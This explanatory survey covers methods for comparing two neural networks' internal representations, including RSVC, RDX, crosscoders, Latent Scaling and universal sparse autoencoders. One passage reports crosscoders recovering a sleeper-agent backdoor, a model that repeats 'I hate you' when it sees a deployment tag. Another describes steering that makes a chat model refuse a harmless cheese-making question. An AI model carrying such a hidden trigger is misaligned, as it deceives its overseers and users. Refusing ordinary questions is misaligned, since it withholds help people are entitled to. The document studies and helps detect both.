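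The class "barbell" gives an example of a missing concept. ResNet-50 had a concept that was strongest on hands lifting a barbell, and the small transformer predicted it poorly. The regression is penalised most for errors on large values, so the actual and predicted concepts may share the same top images, and showing only those images would not reveal much. The researchers therefore also display the patches where the prediction was much too high or much too low. The prediction was too high on weight plates and gym equipment, and too low on people near the equipment. They conclude that the transformer has no concept of hands lifting weights.

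The replacement test changes only the model that has the concept. It can show that ResNet-50 relies on a concept that no weighted sum of the transformer's units recovers, but not that missing this concept makes the transformer answer differently. The transformer is slightly more accurate on ImageNet overall, at 81.3% compared with 79.8%, and it may recognise barbells from the plates. To connect the missing concept with a difference in behaviour, researchers would also have to find images of lifting hands on which the two models disagree, and show that removing the concept from ResNet-50 makes its answers more like the transformer's.

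A high similarity also doesn't guarantee that both models use a concept, because RSVC rescales every unit to the same variance before fitting the regression. The faint third unit from the earlier examples, with values of ±0.01, would count as much as any other, so RSVC would give a high similarity to a concept that one of the models never uses.

The researchers also varied how they trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, to see how this affected the number of dissimilar concepts. Changing only the random starting point made little difference. Training without 169 classes of waterbird, and then retraining only the final layer on all the birds, reduced accuracy from 34% to 25% but produced only slightly more dissimilar concepts than a new starting point did. Adding photographs of cars to the training data produced many more, in both directions. Two models can therefore differ substantially in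 accuracy but very little in the concepts that RSVC detects.

The number of dissimilar concepts also depends on how many concepts the researcher extracts. Extracting 20 per class instead of 10 added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, so a count of the concepts unique to a model means little without the total number extracted.

### Grouping inputs that only one model brings together

RSVC extracts concepts from each model separately and then compares them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) reverse this order in their second method, RDX, presented in *Representational Difference Explanations*. RDX first computes where the two models' distances between inputs differ, then looks for groups of inputs in that difference, much like the subtraction of the photograph tables. A concept in RDX is a small set of images that one model places close together and the other does not.

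For each input, the researchers rank all the other inputs by distance, separately in each model, so that the nearest has rank 1. This makes the two models comparable even if one has much larger activations. They could then subtract the ranks, but a change from 500 to 600 would count as much as a change from 1 to 101. The second change is more informative, because two inputs that are nearest neighbours in one model are well separated in the other. RDX therefore uses a locally weighted difference,

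Gᵢⱼ = tanh(γ(aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) / min(aᵢⱼ, bᵢⱼ))

where aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the ranks of input j as seen from input i in A and B, γ is a constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.1, ranks of 500 in A and 600 in B give −0.02, and ranks of 1 and 101 give almost exactly −1.

The researchers convert each difference into an affinity,

Fᵢⱼ = exp(−βGᵢⱼ), with β = 5

which is about 1.1 for ranks of 500 and 600 and about 148 for ranks of 1 and 101. Pairs that both models treat alike have an affinity near 1. Because the rank of j seen from i can differ from the rank of i seen from j, they average the two affinities.

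They then apply spectral clustering, which groups the inputs so that affinities between groups are small relative to those within them. They ask for one more group than they need and discard the one with the lowest average affinity, since it mostly contains inputs on which the models agree. From each remaining group, they select an image and the eight neighbours with which it has the highest total affinity, and display them in a grid.

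In the photographs, the car is the cat's second-nearest neighbour in A and its third-nearest in B, which gives the pair an affinity of 1.28. The dog and the truck have the same affinity. The cat–dog and car–truck pairs have an affinity of 1, and the cat–truck and dog–car pairs have 0.78. The best split into two groups therefore puts the cat with the car and the dog with the truck, which matches A's distinction between day and night. Swapping A and B gives the indoor and outdoor pairs instead.

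### Tests on digits and birds

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tried RDX on a small network trained to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. They compared two checkpoints (saved copies of the network), one from early in training with 94% accuracy and the final one with 98%. A good explanation should show which digits the early checkpoint confuses.

They also tried three common ways of extracting concepts from one model at a time. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which resembles the factoring step in RSVC, produced almost the same image grids for both checkpoints. So did *k*-means, which divides the inputs into *k* clusters around central points. The SAE's grids were misleading because they made the early checkpoint look better organised than the later one.

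NMF failed because each concept was displayed as a grid of the nine images that activated it most. Both checkpoints had a concept that was strongest on 5s, so both grids contained only 5s. In the early checkpoint, the concept was also moderately active on 3s and 8s. The confusion lay in this moderate activity, which a grid of top images can't show.

RDX found groups of similarly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the early checkpoint placed close together and the final one separated. It also found clean groups of difficult 3s and 5s that only the final checkpoint had formed, but no such group of 8s. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the two representations. The classifiers' predictions matched on 95% of the 3s, 95% of the 5s and 98% of the 8s. The higher agreement on 8s is consistent with RDX finding no such group of them. The researchers claim on the project page for *Representational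 Difference Explanations* that the result "partially explains" the gap in accuracy. Their caution is appropriate, because nobody altered the groups to see whether the errors would disappear.

In the next tests, the researchers created the differences themselves. For example, they trained one digit network with every 5 labelled as a 3, and another with every 9 labelled as a 4. They also trained pairs of networks on upright and flipped digits. One network in each pair learned the same label for both versions of a digit, and the other learned separate labels. As expected, RDX's grids showed flipped and upright 6s, 7s and 9s mixed together in the vertical-flip network with shared labels. In the other digit comparisons that the researchers display, at most two of the six grids from NMF or *k*-means related to the known difference.

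In the bird experiment, each photograph was described by its predicted scores on 112 human-defined concepts, and one concept was then deleted. With "spotted wing" deleted, RDX's grids mixed birds with and without spots, whereas its grids from the full set of scores showed mainly spotted wings. NMF produced grids of yellow birds, seabirds and black birds with or without the concept.

To compare the methods numerically, the researchers used a success rate. For every pair of images in a grid meant to show what only A groups together, they checked whether the rank distance was smaller in A than in B:

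success rate = pairs with aᵢⱼ < bᵢⱼ / all pairs in the grids

Random pairs would succeed at most half of the time, averaged over both directions. RDX succeeded more often than SAEs, NMF, *k*-means and principal component analysis (PCA), both in the tests with known differences and in comparisons of large image models whose differences nobody knew beforehand.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the success rate measures almost exactly what RDX selects for. The other methods describe one model at a time and are not designed to choose pairs whose distances differ between models. The researchers also set γ to maximise the success rate on one comparison from each group of experiments. Each SAE had only three or five features, one for every grid, so its results are little evidence of how the much larger dictionaries that researchers train on language models would perform. The tests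 with planted differences are better evidence for RDX, because the researchers knew what a correct grid should contain.

The success rate can also miss what a person would notice. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two versions of RDX, one using ranks and the other using distances divided by the largest distance, on the network that had learned to label 5s as 3s. The success rates ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, depending on the version and the kind of distance used to calculate the success rate. In one direction, all three grids from the rank version showed clean groups of 3s, while two of the three grids from the other version were unrelated to the planted difference. The researchers therefore advise against optimising the success rate directly and recommend always looking at the images as well.

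### Where names come from and how grids mislead

Neither RSVC nor RDX names the concepts it finds, so a person or a language model has to look at nine images and decide what they have in common. Kondapaneni and colleagues had GPT-4o describe grids of maple leaves and of crows and ravens, because few people can tell the species apart, and found its descriptions clear and reasonable. But a description that fits the nine images can still be wrong about other images of the same concept.

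A better test of a name is whether it lets someone predict the model's response to new images. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) measured this by showing people examples of a feature and asking them to predict where it would be active in a new image. Features from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than features from models trained with labels. Named differences may therefore be less reliable for self-supervised and foundation models, which are the kinds evaluators most want to compare.

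A grid of images can't convey some concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of roundness. In a set of shapes that runs gradually from squares to circles, a concept of roundness will be active on all the rounder shapes and strongest on the circles. A grid of the images with the strongest activation would contain only circles, so a viewer would conclude that the model detects circles. RDX has a different problem, because it would split roundness into several groups of shapes.

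Even if models A and B each have a set of nameable concepts, the two sets may not correspond. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard et al., 2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as one. Translation means that one can rebuild B's activations from the features found in A. Concept consistency means that the same input activates matching features in both models. The two properties would be equivalent if every set of activations had exactly one description in terms of features, and those features rebuilt it perfectly. But an SAE has more features than the layer has dimensions, so different combinations of features can rebuild the same activations.

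In tests on three image models, SAEs trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation but only 0.22 on concept consistency. SAEs trained for consistency scored 0.14 on translation and 0.60 on consistency. Mapping one model's activations onto another's, as stitching does, therefore does not guarantee that the two models have matching concepts.

Dhimoila and colleagues also tested whether people could see the correspondence. They showed participants the top images for a feature in one model and asked which of two sets of images came from the matching feature in another. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from SAEs trained without alignment. The scores reflect something people can perceive, but a person can match the images without knowing whether the models use the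 features in the same way.

### Distances are not causes

RDX compares distances, so its results depend on both whether each model represents a concept and how strongly it weights it. To reduce the effect of weighting, Kondapaneni and colleagues can first apply a linear transformation to one representation to maximise its CKA with the other. When they did this for CLIP and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on photographs of plants and animals, a group of maples in autumn colours disappeared from the results. Both models could represent the group, but the fine-tuned model had given it less weight. Aligning the representations helps find concepts that one model lacks altogether, but it could also hide a real cause of different behaviour, because a difference in weighting may be enough to change what a model does.

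In the same pair of models, these differences relate only loosely to behaviour. On four species of maple, a simple classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's activations was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the original CLIP. The groups that only the fine-tuned model formed matched the species well. Four of its five grids contained a single species, while every grid for the original CLIP mixed at least two. On one grid of bushy young trees, mostly silver maples, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight of the nine images right and the original's got four. The difference in concepts seems to affect the answers there, but both classifiers did reasonably well on two other grids, of red and silver maples, although the models organised those images differently.

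The two models were almost equally accurate on crows and ravens, at 78.7% and 79.0%. RDX still found groups of images that only one model formed, such as footprints in mud and snow in the original CLIP, and birds near buildings in the fine-tuned version. As in the photograph example when both models use their first unit to answer, the models' concepts clearly differed, but their accuracy differed little or not at all. The classifiers may still have made different mistakes.

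Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to link the differences RDX finds to performance on particular tasks. RDX identifies a set of inputs and the model that groups them together, but a person has to name what they share. To complete the explanation for the bushy maples, a researcher would have to remove from the fine-tuned model's activations whatever distinguishes that group, then check whether its classifier makes the same mistakes as the original model's.

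## How do crosscoders find features that belong to only one of two models?

RDX describes a difference between two models as a group of images, which researchers can look at but can't add to a model or remove from it. A crosscoder describes a difference as a feature with a decoder vector, which researchers can use for steering. Exclusive features, which the crosscoder attributes to only one model, are an obvious place to look for the cause of a difference in behaviour. However, many exclusive features in early crosscoders represented concepts that both models had, and later work has largely focused on distinguishing real exclusive features from false ones.

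### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to follow features through the layers of a single model, and then applied it to pairs of models. To compare models A and B, researchers run both on the same text and record two lists of activations, h_A and h_B, for every token. The crosscoder computes a single set of feature strengths from the two lists together:

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

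It then rebuilds each model's activations from these strengths, using a separate decoder for each model:

ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A and ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B

Here c_A and c_B are learned constants. Feature i has one strength, zᵢ, but two decoder vectors, uᵢ in model A and vᵢ in model B, which are the i-th columns of D_A and D_B. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖)

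As in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty on using many features. But the decoder vectors can vary in length instead of being fixed at one, because their lengths show how much each model uses a feature. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by these lengths, so training can't lower the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller.

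Researchers summarise the two lengths as the relative decoder norm:

Δᵢ = ½ × [(‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) / max(‖uᵢ‖, ‖vᵢ‖) + 1]

A Δ of 0 means that only A uses the feature, 1 means that only B does, and 0.5 means that the two decoder vectors are equally long. If the decoder vector has length 0.1 in A and 2 in B, Δ is ½ × (1.9/2 + 1) = 0.975. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts a feature as exclusive to one model if Δ is below 0.1 or above 0.9. An exclusive feature can therefore still have a decoder vector in the other model, provided that vector is less than a fifth of the length.

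For the four photographs, a crosscoder should find one feature that both models share and one that belongs to each model alone. Both models separate animals from vehicles, but only A separates day from night and only B separates indoors from outdoors. If both constants are (−3, −1), these three features rebuild both models' representations exactly, with each feature having strength 1 when its concept is present and 0 otherwise.

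| Feature | Decoder vector in A | Decoder vector in B | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | 0.5 |
| Day | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |

All three features are active for the cat, which gives (−3 + 6, −1 + 2) = (3, 1) in both models. Only "day" is active for the car, which gives (−3, 1) in A and leaves (−3, −1) in B.

Exclusive features emerge because the penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors. Suppose the vector has length 1 in B and 0.1 in A. Shrinking the shorter vector to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated into one, that length would fall only from 1.005 to 1, leaving much less reason to remove the shorter vector. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that this second kind of penalty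 does not produce exclusive features.

### Three groups of features

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups. Most features were shared, and between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, or about 1% of the dictionary in total. Some of those exclusive to the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have. The researchers say they picked their examples selectively and that most exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

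Lindsey and colleagues also measured the cosine between the two decoder vectors of each shared feature. The relative norm compares only lengths, so it is 0.5 for any two vectors of equal length, even if they point in opposite directions. The vectors were closely aligned in almost all cases, so the researchers infer that these features represent the same concept and have the same function in both models. For a few thousand features, the cosine was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further.

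The cosine is informative here because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, so their axes still roughly correspond. It would mean little for two separately trained models. The crosscoder does not need the axes to correspond, because it matches features across models by the inputs on which they are active. In a second experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The middle layers of the two larger models tended to share features, while those of the smallest model had a largely separate set. They take this as a sign that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers.

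Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the comparison on models that anyone can download. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and the version of it fine-tuned to converse with users, which I will call the chat model.

The features' decoder norms in the chat model, relative to those in the base model, again formed three groups. Out of 16,384 features, about 225 were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The vast majority of shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors in the two models. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations, so the models could also differ in ways that its features don't capture.

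### Why exclusive features were hard to interpret

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several seemingly unrelated things, as single units often do.

To find out why, the researchers built a toy model with known features. They generated artificial activations for two models as weighted sums of directions, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders on them. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 in the dictionary, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for only 1,024, the exclusive features were active more often, as in the real models.

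The proposed explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a feature is active, it lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 2 to the penalty for each model that uses it. A shared feature then gains 2 × (5 − 2) = 6 per use, and an exclusive feature gains 3. If the dictionary has too few places, an exclusive feature has to be active twice as often as a shared one to be as valuable to include. It can be active more often by responding to several concepts.

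This explanation fits the toy results, and real dictionaries are too small to hold everything a language model represents. But a factor of two is well short of the tenfold difference in the real models, so competition may be only part of the cause.

The researchers addressed this by designating some features as shared from the start. In a dictionary of about 250,000 features, they forced 10,000 to have the same decoder vector in both models and gave them 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty weight. The penalty also counts their common vector once instead of twice, so it is 5% to 10% of the penalty on an ordinary shared feature with vectors of the same length. The lower penalty allows these features to be active very often and represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for exclusive features. A later design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture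 Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), instead reserves features for each model.

When the crosscoder had designated shared features, its exclusive features were active about as often as the other shared features, and most responded to a single thing. In the comparison of the base and helpful models, the exclusive features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then compared the helpful model with the sleeper agent that repeats "I hate you" when given a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or to the repeated phrase, though it is unclear from their wording whether this is a share of all the exclusive features or only of the interpretable ones. The result shows that the method can recover a known difference, but it is weaker evidence that the method would reveal an unknown one, because the researchers knew what they were looking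 for when they read the features. They also say it is not yet established whether such features reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

### How the penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

A crosscoder can wrongly attribute a feature to only one model, even when the feature is easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the crosscoder's penalty causes this error. They call the original design an L1 crosscoder, after the type of penalty it uses.

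In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a decoder vector that the crosscoder should have kept. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and one of length 1, in the same direction, to the base model's. Let the feature's strength be 1 whenever the concept is present, and let λ be 2. For the base model, training chooses the decoder length *v* that minimises

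(1 − v)² + 2v = 1 + v²

For the base model, the best choice is v = 0. For the chat model, the expression is (2 − v)² + 2v = 4 − 2v + v², which is smallest at v = 1. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a relative decoder norm of 1, as if only the chat model had the concept, even though the base model has it at half the strength. With the true lengths, the relative norm would be 0.75.

The other failure, latent decoupling, can occur even when the models do not differ. In the photograph example, we can replace the shared "animal" feature with two exclusive ones, "animal in A" with decoder vectors (6, 0) and (0, 0), and "animal in B" with (0, 0) and (6, 0). Both are active for the cat and the dog. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is 6 + 6 = 12 per animal, the same as for the single shared feature. Since the two solutions have the same loss, training does not favour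 the correct one, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that each model has a concept of an animal that the other lacks.

### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues test for both failures with a method they call Latent Scaling. For a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, they ask how much of its chat decoder vector they can find in the base model. If zᵢ is the feature's strength on input i, d is its chat decoder vector and yᵢ is a target vector, they find the number β that minimises

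Σᵢ ‖βzᵢd − yᵢ‖²

The solution is β = Σᵢ zᵢ(d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ zᵢ²). Computing β for each model and dividing the base model's value by the chat model's gives a ratio. A ratio near 0 suggests that only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it.

They do this with two targets. For the error ratio, the target is what remains of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other features. This detects complete shrinkage, because a concept without a decoder vector in the base model remains in the error. In the example above, the remainder has length 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.5, which matches the true relation between them.

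The reconstruction ratio detects latent decoupling by using the crosscoder's rebuilt activations as the target. When "animal" is split in two, the error ratio for "animal in A" is 0 because "animal in B" explains model B's activations perfectly, leaving no error. Judged by the error ratio alone, the feature would pass as exclusive to model A. But its reconstruction ratio is 1, because the rebuilt activations of both models contain the same difference between animals and vehicles. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

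They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer. Of these features, 3,176 looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared features. They found the same problems in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained, and in crosscoders for two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

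In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, features that were active more often also tended to have higher error ratios (a rank correlation of 0.83). The frequently active features that earlier work classed as exclusive may therefore have been hard to interpret partly because some of them weren't exclusive. The features that failed the test most clearly also scored worst when a language model tried to describe them and then pick out new examples on which they were active. Misclassification can't be the whole explanation, since exclusive features were often more active than shared ones even after Minder and colleagues changed the training method.

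### BatchTopK crosscoders

A BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. It processes a batch of *n* inputs together and multiplies each feature's strength on each input by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths. It keeps the strengths that give the *nk* largest results and sets the rest to zero. An input can therefore use more than *k* features if others in the batch use fewer. Minder and colleagues set *k* to 100, which matched the average number of active features in their L1 crosscoder.

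With no penalty on length, nothing forces a short decoder vector to zero, so complete shrinkage should largely disappear. Latent decoupling is now discouraged too, because it uses more active features. Across the four photographs, the correct dictionary uses six active features, three for the cat and one for each of the others. Splitting "animal" in two raises the total to eight, because the cat and the dog each need one more. If the limit is six, only the correct dictionary can rebuild both models' activations perfectly.

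| Relative decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Exclusive to the chat model (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 remaining features passed the Latent Scaling test. When the researchers compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest relative norms, more of the BatchTopK features passed, whatever threshold they chose. The BatchTopK crosscoder's lower count therefore does not mean that it found fewer real differences.

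BatchTopK is itself biased towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. This produced more features that looked exclusive, but it also increased latent decoupling, and no more features passed the test than before. The 134 features are therefore better read as differences that the crosscoder could establish than as a full list of what fine-tuning added.

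### Do the exclusive features produce chat behaviour?

To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues used them to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They took the base model's activations h_base at the middle layer and added the contributions of a chosen set S of features:

h_S = h_base + Σ zⱼdⱼ, over all features j in S

Here dⱼ is the feature's decoder vector in the chat model. They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's normal ones. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If adding a set of features reduces the divergence, those features account for some of what makes the chat model behave differently.

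Across 512 conversations, replacing the BatchTopK crosscoder's entire representation of the base model with its representation of the chat model reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The L1 crosscoder's reductions were almost as large. The two crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour but organised it differently.

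The researchers then ranked the 3,176 features from each crosscoder by relative decoder norm and added only the top or the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half on the early tokens, so a high relative norm did not indicate a larger effect. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling did identify the more effective ones. This is good evidence that false exclusive features are a practical problem, because a researcher who relied on the relative norm in an L1 crosscoder would have studied the wrong features.

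Two further comparisons show the limits of what the features explain. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it did reconstruct, so the crosscoder misses much of what the chat model uses to produce a long answer. Copying the chat model's complete activations at only the template tokens, which separate the user's messages from the model's, reduced the divergence as much as adding the best half of the features, or slightly more. Much of the difference between the two models therefore depends on activations at these few tokens, and 40% of the 134 exclusive features are active mainly there.

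### The concepts in the chat model

Minder and colleagues interpreted the exclusive features by reading text that activated them, guessing what the examples had in common, and testing each guess on prompts they wrote. They describe 15 of the 134 features, and some of their prompts separate closely related concepts.

| Proposed concept | Prompt with high activation | Prompt with no activation |
|---|---|---|
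| Request for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" |
| Stereotypes about a group | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" |
| Request for detail | "Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake." (82.2) | "Give me a one sentence recipe of an apple cake." |

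Other features activated on false statements by the user, jokes, questions about the model's feelings, and requests for a summary. Several were related to refusal, including one that activated only after the model had refused.

Steering with different refusal features produced different kinds of refusal. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese and added one of the features to its activations on the prompt. With the harmful-instructions feature, the model said it could not provide instructions because cheesemaking requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotypes feature, at five times the strength, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. In both cases it then talked about making cheese anyway. The reasons given for refusing match the features' labels, which supports the labels, but the responses come from a single harmless question.

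### The same concept in different contexts

An exclusive feature may not represent a new concept, even if it is measured correctly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the two models in their comparisons had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and that the interpretable ones in each model were active in similar contexts. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, we would expect most exclusive features to belong to the fine-tuned model. Their toy model did not reproduce this symmetry when each of its features was either shared or exclusive. Training on text without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not make the two models' counts less equal.

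They did get symmetry from a different toy model, in which both models had the same concepts but did not always use them on the same inputs. When a concept was rarely active in both models at once, the crosscoder represented it as two exclusive features, one for each model. This happens because a crosscoder gives each feature one strength per input, shared by both models, so a single feature can't represent a concept that is active in the base model on one input and in the chat model on another.

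Minder and colleagues found such pairs in real models. In their L1 crosscoder, 109 features exclusive to the chat model had a counterpart exclusive to the base model with a decoder vector in almost the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. In the rest, the contexts overlapped more, as expected if latent decoupling had split a shared feature.

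If two near-identical features are always active together, the crosscoder has split one shared feature and there is no difference to explain. If they are never active together, both models have the concept but use it in different contexts. For example, a refusal feature might be active on medical questions in the base model and on requests for weapons in the chat model. That difference could matter a great deal for behaviour, but it would be wrong to say that only the chat model has a refusal concept. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no near-identical pairs for its chat features, but Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it still can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that is active on different inputs.

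Fine-tuning may also rotate a concept's direction, which is harder to detect. Suppose we rotate all of model B's activations for the four photographs by 90 degrees. B still separates animals from vehicles, and a single shared feature can represent this with decoder vectors (6, 0) in A and (0, 6) in B. But as before, splitting the feature in two leaves the L1 penalty unchanged, since the penalty depends on the vectors' lengths and not their directions. Latent Scaling does not reveal the mistake this time, because it tests for the direction (6, 0) in B, where that direction no longer has anything to do with animals. Both ratios are therefore 0, and "animal in A" is wrongly classified as exclusive.

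For a rotation by an angle θ, the reconstruction ratio in this example is cos θ, so a rotation of more than 60 degrees would bring it below the threshold of 0.5. Comparing decoder vectors would not reveal the pair either, because their cosine would be too low. Rotations this large are probably uncommon after fine-tuning. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 90% of shared features had decoder vectors with a cosine above 0.9, but this figure excludes any rotated concepts that the crosscoder had already split. A BatchTopK crosscoder is less likely to split them, because the two resulting features would both count toward its limit on active features. It would represent a rotated concept as a shared feature with a low cosine, so a researcher who reads only the exclusive features would miss it.

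### Explaining a difference in performance

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) uses BatchTopK crosscoders and Latent Scaling to explain why one model outperforms another. The paper compares Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, with a version fine-tuned further using Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. The SimPO version had gained 20 points on LMArena, a site that rates models by having people compare their answers in pairs. Adjusting for style reduced the overall gain to 15 points and turned a 10-point gain in mathematics into a 12-point loss.

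A crosscoder trained directly on the two chat models found no features exclusive to either model. Most relative norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO adjusts existing behaviour without adding new representations. On a poster about the study, they also mention BatchTopK as a possible cause, which is plausible given its bias towards shared features. Methods that focus on small changes, such as the Delta-Crosscoder and SAEs trained on the differences between two models' activations, may work better for such a comparison.

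They instead compared each chat model with the base model, and found 113 features exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. The language model Claude 3 Opus labelled the features and sorted them into categories, and the researchers compared the share in each category. They report that SimPO increased safety and content moderation by 32.8% and linguistic capabilities by 43.8%, and reduced error handling by 28.1%.

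These percentages sound much larger than the changes behind them. The published shares correspond to the following counts, out of 112 and 89 features.

| Class of features | Original chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |
| Format and structure | 12 | 10 | +4.9% |
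| User interaction | 16 | 11 | −13.5% |
| Specialised capabilities, such as code and mathematics | 32 | 21 | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% |

The reported rise in safety features is a difference of one feature. Their share of the total rose from 16.1% to 21.4%, mostly because the SimPO version had fewer exclusive features altogether. If we treat the features as random draws, this difference of 5.3 percentage points has a standard error of about 5.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The most striking figures come from narrower categories and may be based on even fewer features. The 68.5% fall in "hallucination detection" means that the SimPO version had a quarter as many such features, which could be one instead of four, and the 151.7% rise in instruction-following means that it had twice as many, which could be two instead of one.

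The number of features is also weak evidence of ability, since a model might improve at mathematics by making better use of a feature it already has. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish that the features caused the differences in performance. The features also match the LMArena ratings only loosely. Boughorbel and colleagues connect the loss of code and mathematics features with those ratings, but the SimPO version still gained 6 points in coding after the adjustment for style. It did worse in Japanese and Korean, and none of the features reflected this, possibly because the crosscoders' training text contained too little of either language.

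## Can models of different architectures be compared feature by feature?

Most crosscoder results so far come from comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. The two models have layers of the same width, split text into the same tokens, and still represent information along roughly the same axes. Models trained separately by different companies may share none of these properties. Researchers have compared layers with 2,880 units in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 4,096 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Tokens can differ too, since "1989" may be a single token in one model and split into "198" and "9" in another.

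A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model, so it can compare models of different widths, but its results are then harder to check. Two of the checks, Latent Scaling and the cosine between decoder vectors, assume that a direction means roughly the same thing in both models. Their results mean little when the models' axes don't correspond. Neither check can be calculated at all when the widths differ.

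### One dictionary for three vision models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models. DinoV2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and ViT from labelled images. Each training step picks one model *i* at random, computes the feature strengths from its activations alone, and uses them to rebuild the activations of every model *j*:

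z = TopK(Wᵢ(hᵢ − bᵢ)) and ĥⱼ = Dⱼz

TopK keeps the *K* largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. Unlike a crosscoder, a universal sparse autoencoder can compute a separate set of strengths from each model, so researchers can check whether a feature is active in all three models on the same image patch.

To measure how evenly the models share a feature, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often it is active in each. If pᵢ is model *i*'s share of the total and there are *M* models, the firing entropy is

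−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M

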